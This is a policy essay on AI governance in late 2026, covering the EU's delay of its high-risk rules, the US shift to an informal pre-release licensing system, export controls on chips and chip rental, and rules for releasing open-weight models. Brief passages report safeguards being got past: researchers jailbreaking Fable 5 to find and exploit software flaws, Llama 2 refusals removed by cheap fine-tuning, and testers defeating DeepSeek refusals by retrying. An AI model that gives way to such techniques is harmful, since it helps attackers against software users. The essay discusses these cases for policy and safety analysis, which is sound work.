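The omnibus took away protection that people in the EU were due to receive. If a biased program rejects a job applicant in Warsaw in early 2027, the applicant can still rely on discrimination and data protection law, but the AI Act won't yet have required the employer's software supplier to test for that bias. Companies that prepared on time gained little over those that waited. The EU has also ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention and plans to implement it largely through the AI Act, so the delay postpones part of that commitment too.

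The EU's high-risk rules, though delayed, remain law and will apply automatically in December 2027 unless lawmakers act again, whereas Britain has no such rules and would have to pass a new statute to get them. The sixteen-month delay harms the people it affects, but on most plausible assumptions it harms them less than never having the rules would.

Other governments watch what the EU does because of its size. If the EU had also postponed its duties on frontier developers, it would have weakened the case for Japan's bill and strengthened Jonathan Reynolds's case against a British law. Singapore's inaction hardly affects what other governments do. An EU delay to the frontier duties would therefore probably do more harm than a smaller state's failure to adopt any.

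However, the EU did not delay them, so the omnibus did less damage to shared rules on frontier AI than Britain's refusal to legislate. The high-risk rules mainly protect people inside the EU, and no wider group of states was negotiating common limits on hiring software or exam scoring. With the omnibus, the EU retreated from its own promises but undercut others' rules only in a weak sense. The 2023 attempt failed, but it was more serious because it targeted the duties that other governments later copied.

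The delay may still hurt the EU as a negotiator. The EU has renewed its push for a global AI pact since the US midterm elections in November, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times article, and other governments can point out that it couldn't keep to its own timetable. A second delay would strengthen their argument. Only one standard had been published by October 2026 and the rest were unfinished, so companies may well ask for another postponement before December 2027. They now know that the Commission can change its mind within four months of ruling one out.

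## The United States: leaving joint commitments and pressing allies to loosen theirs

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that the European Commission is questioning, are American. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the president, they and Google DeepMind, whose parent company is also American, have a clear lead over all other developers. Other governments can set conditions for selling a model in their markets, but only the United States can easily regulate how these companies build a model, use it internally and choose who sees it first. When American rules are weak, allied laws cannot fully make up for them, and an American order can cut allies off from models they were counting on. Both happened between January 2025 and September 2026. As of early December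 2026, the United States had no federal statute on frontier models, but its government was reviewing new models under a secret framework.

### From founder to critic

The Biden administration helped build much of what its successor abandoned. It set up an American testing institute in November 2023, signed the Seoul texts the following May and announced the international network of institutes that autumn. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, writes that the G7's code of conduct drew heavily on leading companies' promises to the Biden White House. But the administration had sought exemptions for private companies from the Council of Europe's convention before signing it.

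President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the duty to report very large training runs. This is a clearer case of undercutting than anything Japan, Singapore or Britain has done, because he removed an existing restriction while the Seoul ministers were supposed to be working out risk thresholds. The order covered models sold worldwide, and Trump had campaigned on the claim that it hindered American innovation. The loss was modest, though, because the order only required developers to report to the government, not to pass a test.

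Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance addressed the Paris AI summit. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He invited other countries to follow the American model if it suited them. He said some foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that". His examples were the EU's laws on online content and privacy. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

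The American government stayed in the network of institutes, but in June 2025 it renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the additional job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Institutes in London, Tokyo and Singapore now run joint tests with a body whose duties include resisting rules that their own governments might write. The Seoul texts have no withdrawal procedure, but because they are non-binding, a government can abandon the plan by doing no more work on it.

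### The 2025 G7 statement

G7 leaders adopted the *Statement on AI for Prosperity* in Canada on 17 June 2025 (G7, 2025). They made commitments on AI in public services, small businesses, energy and developing countries, but did not mention the biological or cyber threats that their 2023 code had covered. The word "safety" does not appear in the statement, and "safe" occurs once, in the title of a 2024 plan about AI at work. The leaders did not disown the 2023 code, however, and promised to raise awareness of the system through which companies report on how they follow it.

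Kraus considers the Trump administration the chief reason for the change in tone, alongside competition with China, industry lobbying and AI's commercial success. But evidence from the G7 Research Group, which tracks the summits' commitments, suggests that Trump's presence alone doesn't explain a 2025 text that leaves out most of the risks. Canada designed that text, and when it hosted in 2018, with Trump in office and fully on board, 21 of the 24 AI commitments dealt with risks. By 2025 his administration was firmly hostile to AI regulation, and a host who wanted a joint statement could have anticipated its objections without hearing any. American influence is therefore likely, but this is still an inference.

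### What the administration has demanded

Most of the documented pressure on allies concerns taxes and rules for online platforms. In an order signed in February 2025, Trump planned tariffs against foreign measures such as digital services taxes and told his trade representative to consider reopening investigations into such taxes in six countries, including France, Italy and Britain. In June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, which Canada dropped two days later. In August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or platform laws he considered discriminatory. In December the trade representative's office named European companies, including Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions if the EU continued to penalise American ones.

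The United States has made fewer demands about AI law itself. In spring 2025 the US mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice for general-purpose models, and Kraus reports wider lobbying against the AI Act's implementation. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House complained that too many international efforts had "advocated for burdensome regulations".

Bilateral deals contain milder terms. In August 2025 the United States and the EU promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", though the Commission insisted that its digital laws were not negotiable. South Korea agreed in November that its digital laws, including those on platforms, would not discriminate against American companies. Technology agreements with Britain and Japan that autumn favoured "pro-innovation" AI policy but also provided for cooperation between testing institutes. American officials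 suspended the British agreement in December 2025, reportedly in part over Britain's digital services tax. None of these texts requires an ally to drop a duty on frontier developers, but a minister drafting one would still have to consider whether American negotiators would treat it as a trade barrier.

### How much did the pressure change?

U.S. pressure succeeded most clearly against Canada's tax, which the government gave up almost immediately after Trump made an explicit threat. No case involving frontier safety rules is as clear. The nearest is in Britain, where the Guardian, citing unnamed sources, reported that ministers delayed their AI bill to align with Trump. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules is weaker evidence, because it did not change the duties on frontier models. And as Kraus points out, France turned against binding rules for general-purpose models in 2023, a year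 before Trump won his second term.

American pressure probably did more to discourage new rules than to remove existing ones. This influence is hard to document because bills that governments never introduce leave little trace. It is also easy to exaggerate, since ministers who already wanted lighter rules could blame the Americans for them.

### The administration's reasons

The administration's main argument is about competition with China. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that made many Americans fear for their country's lead in AI. In Paris, Vance argued that restricting AI would paralyse a promising technology and protect established companies from newcomers. He credited America's open regulatory environment with attracting investment and expected more than half of the world's AI spending in 2028 to go to the United States.

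Officials also regard foreign digital rules as discrimination against American companies. Trump called the EU's fines on Apple, Google and Meta "a form of taxation". A third reason is that some Republicans see AI safety as a cover for left-wing policies on speech, race and gender. Kraus accepts that this view has some basis, because the G7 code touches on misinformation and diversity.

Competition with China is a serious objection to slowing American developers alone. It is a much weaker objection to the EU's duties on frontier models, because Chinese companies that sell in Europe must meet them too. The objection is also hard to reconcile with the administration's approval of advanced chip sales to China. The complaint about discrimination is partly fair, since a compute threshold mainly affects American companies. But that is because they train most of the largest models, and Mistral would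 face the same duties if one of its models crossed the threshold.

The administration applied the same reasoning at home in December 2025, when Trump signed an order to curb states' power to regulate AI. The order also matters to allies, since Japan's working group cited California's frontier AI law as a reason for its own bill.

### The order of June 2026 and the withdrawal of two models

By spring 2026 the administration had begun to worry about the models themselves. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and one of Trump's economic advisers suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". Just Security reports that Trump pulled a draft executive order in May, hours before the signing ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies in the race with China.

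He signed a version of the order on 2 June. Under its voluntary framework, developers give the government early access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Lobbying had reportedly cut this from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted that the review focuses on advanced cyber capabilities and other national security concerns, and that the order expressly creates no licensing or pre-clearance requirement.

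Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models already on sale. It told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States and even if the person worked for Anthropic. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. Because it couldn't check its users' nationality in that time, it shut off both models for everyone.

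Researchers at Amazon had prompted the order by getting past Fable's safeguards and using it to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied this standard to every developer. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated. The company did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted a statute to set out a transparent and technically grounded process for using that power.

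On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

### Is this licensing?

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), an October article on the legal site Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice. Adam Conner had argued in August for the Center for American Progress, where he works, that no single step created a licensing regime but that the steps together amount to one. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. OpenAI launched the model broadly after officials reportedly gave their approval on 8 July. After what happened to Anthropic,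 a company would be unwise to treat such a request as optional.

Even Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, shares this judgement. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that he described an intervention over Mythos that Anthropic could in theory have ignored as "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

In June and July the government decided who could use the best models of two leading developers, and when, which is what a licensing authority does. The two objections to calling this licensing concern the system's legal form. No published rule obliges a developer to apply for permission, and the government has forced a withdrawal only once. Its legal power to do so is also uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog raises the problem that letting someone use a model may not count as exporting it.

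Licensing authorities normally publish their criteria, but the American framework's threshold for covered models is classified. RUSI contrasts the framework with the EU's published legal powers to demand access. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not release it, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to.

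The United States therefore has weaker formal rules than the EU, but it has sometimes controlled releases more strictly than any ally. The EU, Britain and Japan do not require approval before release, so American policy in 2026 is not simply deregulation. But other governments can't align their laws with a threshold they are not allowed to see, or rely on a practice that the president can drop without telling them. The framework also wasn't designed to protect them, since it lets the American government see a new model first.

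### What happened to allied users and testers

The June order applied to allies and rivals alike. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos early that month after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access within days. Legion, a legal AI start-up, sued because its developers in Canada had lost access to the models, according to SC Media UK. A University of Surrey paper concluded from this that mid-sized countries should negotiate guarantees of access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts.

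The problem lasted longer for testing institutes. Britain's AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before releasing it to approved partners on 1 September. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

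On 24 September, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the American government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Only weeks earlier, however, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. That test is consistent with the stated policy if American testers had already finished with the model.

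The security reason for testing in the United States first is understandable, since a model that can find flaws in British software can find them in American software too. But if the American review takes 30 days and a company in a hurry launches on day 31, British testers get no time with the model before release, even though nobody has refused them access.

The administration then changed its mind. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could again share models with the institute early, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, as the EU already requires and Japan plans to require. Both decisions brought American policy closer to its allies' policies. But the institute had lost and regained its early access within about six weeks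 without any change in British policy.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Conner had urged the next Congress to hold hearings on the secret framework if the current one would not, and the new committee chairs will be able to subpoena documents about it. Tech Policy Press describes one pending bill that would require independent audits and security testing of frontier systems, but it will have to be reintroduced if it doesn't pass by January. A new law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. If one passed, allies could at least read its criteria and write their own rules to match. But Congress can't make the president sign an international declaration, so joint commitments will probably remain up to him until January 2029.

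## Chips and rented computing: how allied territory can weaken export controls

Washington pressed its allies to keep AI rules light, but it has asked them for stricter rules on chips. Since October 2022 it has tried to stop China from getting the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It needs help from friendly states because no country makes these chips alone. The newest American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts renting the chips to Chinese companies anywhere in the world. As of early December, companies and host governments were still working out what it required of them.

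### From design to data centre

An AI chip passes through several stages before a developer can train a model on it.

1. **Design.** American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading AI chips.
2. **Lithography.** A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which print the finest patterns. It also leads in the older deep ultraviolet machines, where Japan's Nikon competes.
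3. **Other tools.** Factories need further machines to deposit, etch, clean and inspect thin layers of material. American and Japanese companies make most of the best ones.
4. **Fabrication.** TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the leading AI chips. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that sits beside them.
5. **Servers.** American companies such as Dell and Super Micro, and several Taiwanese ones, build the chips into servers. Distributors in many countries resell them.
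6. **Data centres.** The servers can run wherever there is enough electricity and a good network connection.

The supply chain from chipmaking machines to rented computing has few suppliers at the start and many possible hosts at the end. The Dutch government can keep extreme ultraviolet machines out of China by itself, because no other country makes them. The United States needs Japan's cooperation to do the same with etching machines. At the last stage, a Chinese company looking for computing power can try operators in dozens of countries and may need only one to agree.

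The supplier countries have no strong body to coordinate their export controls. In 2022 the United States proposed a group with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, known as Chip 4, which did not include the Netherlands. An article in Taiwan News says the group has produced little policy coordination because of tensions among its members and pressure from China.

### Chip-making tools: the months before the allies joined

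The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the first of the current rules on 7 October 2022. These required licences for advanced chips and for tools going to Chinese factories that could make them. They also stopped Americans from helping to run such factories. Lam Research, a large American toolmaker, expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion in revenue in 2023. BIS revised the rules a year after issuing them, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

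Dutch and Japanese competitors did not yet face equivalent rules. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments reportedly reached an understanding in January 2023 but published no text. Japan announced its controls in March and the Netherlands published its own in June, and each took effect weeks or months later.

| Equipment | When controls on sales to China began |
|---|---|
| ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines | The Dutch government had withheld a licence since 2019 |
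| 23 types of Japanese equipment, including some for etching, cleaning and lithography | 23 July 2023 |
| ASML's newer immersion machines (NXT:2000i and later) | 1 September 2023, though ASML could deliver under existing licences until the end of the year |
| Two older immersion models (NXT:1970i and 1980i) | November 2023 under US rules, for advanced factories only; September 2024 under Dutch rules |
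| Deep ultraviolet machines without immersion | Not covered by the Dutch rules of 2023 and 2024 |

Immersion machines, which shine deep ultraviolet light through a film of water to sharpen the pattern, mattered most. A factory can print finer lines with them by exposing the same layer several times, though this is slow and wastes more chips. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made at the 7-nanometre level, reportedly using ASML immersion machines along with American tools. Controls that start late don't remove machines already installed, which can run for many years if well maintained.

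The Japanese controls therefore began about nine months after the American ones, and the main Dutch controls began almost eleven months after. ASML's sales to China rose from about €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, as the Dutch controls were starting. Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, made about 47% of its sales in China in early 2024.

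Not all of that resulted from the gap. ASML said that it was mostly filling old orders from Chinese customers, who had previously received less than half of what they asked for, and that the machines were for less advanced chips. American toolmakers also sold a great deal to China. In October 2025 the US House of Representatives' committee on China calculated that Chinese customers had bought $38 billion of equipment in 2024 from the five largest toolmakers, three of them American. These sales were legal, and were 66% higher than in 2022. But the committee also found that differences between the three countries' rules had let foreign toolmakers sell to some Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not supply.

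Washington created the gap itself by acting before it had persuaded its allies, who agreed to nothing until January 2023. The months of delay after that fit the definition of undercutting better, because there was by then a shared plan. The Dutch government needed time to write a regulation, but it also let ASML keep delivering newer machines for four months after the regulation took effect, and ASML profited.

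The United States could restrict exports of many foreign chipmaking tools without an ally's agreement, because the tools contain American parts or depend on American technology. BIS claimed authority over more of them in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), but it exempted exports from countries that had their own controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands. An ally could therefore keep its own licensing system if it used that system to control these exports.

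### Servers through Singapore

After DeepSeek released its model in January 2025, many Americans asked where the company had got its chips. Suspicion fell on Singapore partly because of Nvidia's accounts. Customers billed in Singapore provided 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, or more than $23 billion, but products shipped there made up less than 2%.

The billing and delivery figures measure different things. If a multinational handles its purchasing from a Singapore office, Nvidia records the sale there even if the servers go straight to a data centre in another country. The billing figure is therefore almost no guide to smuggling. The delivery figure is a better guide to what Singapore's customs officers could have inspected. It was 2% of Nvidia's revenue that year, or about $2.6 billion.

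The prosecutions concern servers that did enter Singapore. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reported that Dell and Super Micro servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. Police acted on an anonymous tip and charged three men in February 2025. Prosecutors allege that, between November 2023 and February 2025, executives of the Aperia group falsely told suppliers that one of its companies would be the end user of the servers.

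The charges are for fraud, not for breaking export controls. Singaporean ministers said in 2025 that the country was not obliged to enforce other states' unilateral controls, though it would not tolerate companies using deception to get round them. This leaves a fairly large gap in enforcement, because prosecutors can act if a buyer lies to Dell about where a server is going but would have a much weaker case if the buyer told the truth and the seller shipped it anyway.

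By July 2026 prosecutors had charged a fourth person and four companies, and police had seized or frozen assets worth about S$56 million, nearly all of it in one bungalow. In November, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) reported charges against a fifth person. *Nvidia chips fraud* (AsiaOne, 2026) described him as the director of a Singapore firm and put the number of servers at 917. No verdict had been reported by early December 2026, some 22 months after the first charges, and the authorities had not publicly shown where the servers ended up.

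So far the case supports Singapore's claim that it takes such conduct seriously, but slow prosecutions of a few people may not deter much in a trade this profitable. Such schemes also do not necessarily begin with a lax ally. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, put that company's purchases at about $2.5 billion over 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say a substantial portion went to China. No court has convicted the three.

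### Renting what you may not buy

A Chinese developer could use restricted chips without smuggling them by renting access over a network. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, was doing this through Datasection, a Tokyo company that had previously sold data analysis and marketing services. According to the newspaper's account, quoted in Zuhair's *China's Tencent Gains Access to the "Banned" NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 AI Chips*, Datasection had won more than $1.2 billion in contracts from one large customer for much of the capacity of 15,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. People familiar with the matter identified the customer as Tencent. Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* gives the chips' locations as Osaka and Sydney.

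Datasection has never confirmed the customer's name. Its chief executive told Barron's, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026) shows how much the business mattered to Datasection. The company's revenue grew more than tenfold to 33.6 billion yen in the year to March 2026, and 30.5 billion of that came through a single Tokyo intermediary.

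The deal was lawful because export controls traditionally cover transfers of goods, and renting out computing is a service. Suppose Tencent wants to train a model on 1,000 Blackwell chips. Nvidia needs a licence to sell them to Tencent in Shenzhen. It also needs one to sell them to a Tencent subsidiary in Osaka, because since November 2023 the rule has depended on where the buyer is headquartered, not where the chips are delivered, as BIS confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But if a Japanese company buys the chips, puts them in the same Osaka building and rents all 1,000 to Tencent, the chips stay with the Japanese company and Tencent receives only a computing service. American rules already restricted some training for military or intelligence purposes, but they still allowed ordinary commercial rental.

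While access lasts, renting chips is nearly as good for a developer as owning them. Tencent's engineers could send in data, train a model and download the result. The main drawback is that the chips' owner or a government can cut off access.

Companies from several friendly countries were in this business, as were American ones. Trivium China's *ByteDance taps cloud loophole to access Nvidia chips* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report about a Singaporean provider. ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (2026) described the largest of these deals. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) covered a British company whose contracts are at different stages.

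| Provider | Home country | Reported customer | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasection | Japan | Tencent | Over $1.2 billion; much of 15,000 chips in Japan and Australia |
| Aolani Cloud | Singapore | ByteDance | Over $2.5 billion of Nvidia systems outside China |
| Oracle | United States | Tencent | $7 billion over five years; about 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia |
| Nscale | United Kingdom | Tencent, ByteDance and others | About $3 billion, including about 6,000 chips in Indonesia |

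This makes it hard to accuse Japan of defecting. It had joined the controls on chip-making tools, but no agreement covered rental, and the United States let its own companies do the same on a larger scale. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Industry and several allies protested. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but it took 18 months to fill the gap on rental.

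### The rule of November 2026

BIS closed much of the gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will give a large amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS will judge applications case by case. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator must apply for a licence.

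The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's older H100 scores about 15,800, so around 760 of them reach the threshold, as do about 330 B200 chips from the Blackwell generation. Datasection's 15,000 chips come to at least 45 times the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that operators must add up the computing power of data centres that are linked and work as one. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face future export restrictions.

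A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Japan is not on that list, but the rental rule still covers Japanese data centres. The Korean site iNews24 (2026) reported that an earlier draft included Norway, a treaty ally, and South Africa. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this second part if they file reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean one can, and Singapore might reasonably suspect that commercial interest influenced the exemption.

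Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, noted that the administration's rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing chips to China, which it denies. But pressure to act had been building for longer. In January the House had voted 369 to 22 for a bill giving the Commerce Department authority over remote access, and the Senate had yet to act on it. The bill also hints at a legal weakness, since Congress would hardly need to grant a power the department clearly had. BIS instead tied the new rule to the export and transfer of the chips themselves. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are open to challenge.

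Early signs suggest that the rule matters. Ganglani (2026) reported in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer to train. This is fairly strong evidence, because executives have reason to reassure investors. Tencent expected little effect on its existing models, which it can run on Chinese chips. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported that Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia it was temporarily suspending shipments. Nscale's contracts also came under review.

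Host governments have reacted cautiously. Singapore said it was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Malaysia said on 12 November, shortly before the rule came out, that it was considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of advanced chips, iNews24 reported. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. A Malaysian law would help more than the threat alone, because Malaysian officials, unlike BIS, can visit a data centre in Johor at any time.

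### The United States sells chips to China itself

The Trump administration approved chip sales to China while asking other countries to hold back. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet earlier limits. It reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, with a 25% cut for the government. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the government's measure of performance.

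BIS put the new policy into effect in January with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It now considers applications to sell such chips to China case by case, whereas before it presumed it would refuse them. The conditions, set out in the Federal Register, cap shipments of a product to China at half the amount sold for use in the United States, and require buyers to screen their own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. The administration therefore set conditions on remote access inside China ten months before it restricted rental abroad.

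Such conditions are hard to enforce once the chips have been delivered. Reuters found procurement records showing that a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200 chips in October 2026 despite being on an American blacklist. The records don't show whether those chips came from an approved sale or the grey market.

The administration has a serious argument for selling chips to China. If Chinese developers can buy American chips, they have less reason to buy Chinese ones, and China stays dependent on a supplier that Washington can cut off. On this view, selling chips is consistent with asking the Dutch and Japanese to withhold chipmaking machines. But Chinese policy weakens the argument. Regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 even after Washington cleared it, and Alibaba and Tencent are turning to domestic chips.

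Dutch or Japanese ministers might also see the bargain differently, because ASML and Tokyo Electron give up sales for a security policy, while Nvidia now makes sales that the policy used to forbid and the US Treasury takes a share. That would make it awkward for a Dutch minister to defend the controls to ASML's workers. It also makes the controls look negotiable, so an ally might prefer to wait for the next American reversal before passing a costly rule.

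There is little public evidence that this has happened. Neither country appears to have loosened its controls on tools in response to the American sales, or to have cited those sales as a reason for refusing new controls. Allies may keep their controls because they have their own worries about China or fear American penalties. One can say only that the sales gave them a better argument for refusing the next request. If the Dutch or Japanese government used that argument in private talks, outsiders would probably not know.

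### A control on China is not a safety rule

These controls are a poor guide to how allies would treat a safety agreement, because military rivalry shapes them at least as much as concern about AI itself. In the November rule, BIS justified the restrictions by citing weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Some of those dangers also appear in the Seoul ministers' statement on frontier models. But the controls apply according to who is using the chips, whereas a safety rule would apply according to what they are used for. Under export law, an American developer can buy 100,000 chips and train a model without testing it, while a Chinese developer would need a licence even if it tested every model carefully.

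Datasection's contracts therefore undercut American export policy without necessarily weakening any rule on frontier safety. Whether they made AI more dangerous depends on a disputed judgement about the race between the United States and China. If slower Chinese progress gives American developers more time to be careful, renting chips to Tencent took away some of that time. But American developers also race each other, and they might not slow down at all.

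The controls could also make a wider agreement harder to reach. China is unlikely to welcome inspections of its data centres by governments that are trying to deprive it of chips. Lau predicted that the new restrictions would speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. If he is right, friendly states will gradually lose their control over the supply of computing power, which some proposed safety treaties would rely on for enforcement.

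The allies' motives differ as well. A Dutch government that resists a ban on ASML's machines may be protecting exports, or may think the United States is mainly protecting its own technological lead. Either way, it could still support compulsory testing of frontier models. The chip cases are better evidence of the practical problems of joint controls, which a safety agreement would also face: allies' rules start on different dates, officials lose track of goods after resale, and companies find activities that nobody thought to regulate.

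## Open-weight models released from allied countries

A Chinese company that rents chips abroad loses access as soon as the operator cuts it off, but a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. A rule on release therefore has to apply before publication, and as of early December 2026 no allied government requires developers to get permission first.

### Why nobody can undo a release

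A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can monitor for misuse, block dangerous answers, ban customers and switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. In July, the British AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explained that developers permanently lose these options when they publish a model's weights, because anyone can copy the files and run them without monitoring.

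One safeguard is stored in the weights themselves, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. But someone who has the weights can weaken it by training the model a little further on examples of it complying. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed most of the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 70B in this way for under $200. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal without retraining the model, by trying again a few times.

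If the European Commission finds that a model published two months earlier gives real help to people making biological weapons, it can fine the developer and order it to take the files down. Copies already downloaded will still work, and someone may strip out the safeguards and post the result elsewhere. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training compute, and removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

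### What the law requires before publication

*Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 comparison of European, American, British and Chinese policy, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. Allied countries' laws differ a good deal.

| Jurisdiction | Duty before publishing a very capable model's weights | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, notify the Commission | 10^25 operations |
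| South Korea | Identify, assess and reduce risks, and report to the science ministry | 10^26 |
| California | Publish a report on the model; the largest developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk | 10^26 |
| United States (federal) | None | None |
| United Kingdom | None | None |
| Japan | None; the government is drafting a bill | Not yet set |

The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some of its requirements. A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. A foreign developer does not need an EU representative either. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, so a research-only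 licence doesn't qualify.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so developers of open-weight models in that category have the same duties as developers of closed ones. Lawmakers explained in the Act's recitals that early notification is especially important for open-source models because it may be harder to make them comply after release.

South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026. Haggard and McKinney (2026) note in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* that the law covers foreign systems that affect the Korean market, and that the ministry is still writing much of the practical detail. The penalties are light, with fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) and a grace period of at least a year.

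In Britain, a developer can publish weights without telling the government. Japan's planned bill concerns services with users in Japan. That description fits a hosted chatbot better than downloadable weights, so the drafters will have to decide whether publishing weights counts as providing a service.

In 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence on open models, compare it with set thresholds and act if the risks became large enough. The government never turned this into a rule. Its voluntary 2026 framework reportedly did not cover open models as of August (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that Washington debated a ban on open weights that summer and decided against it. Export controls offer limited help because they generally don't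 apply to published software. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

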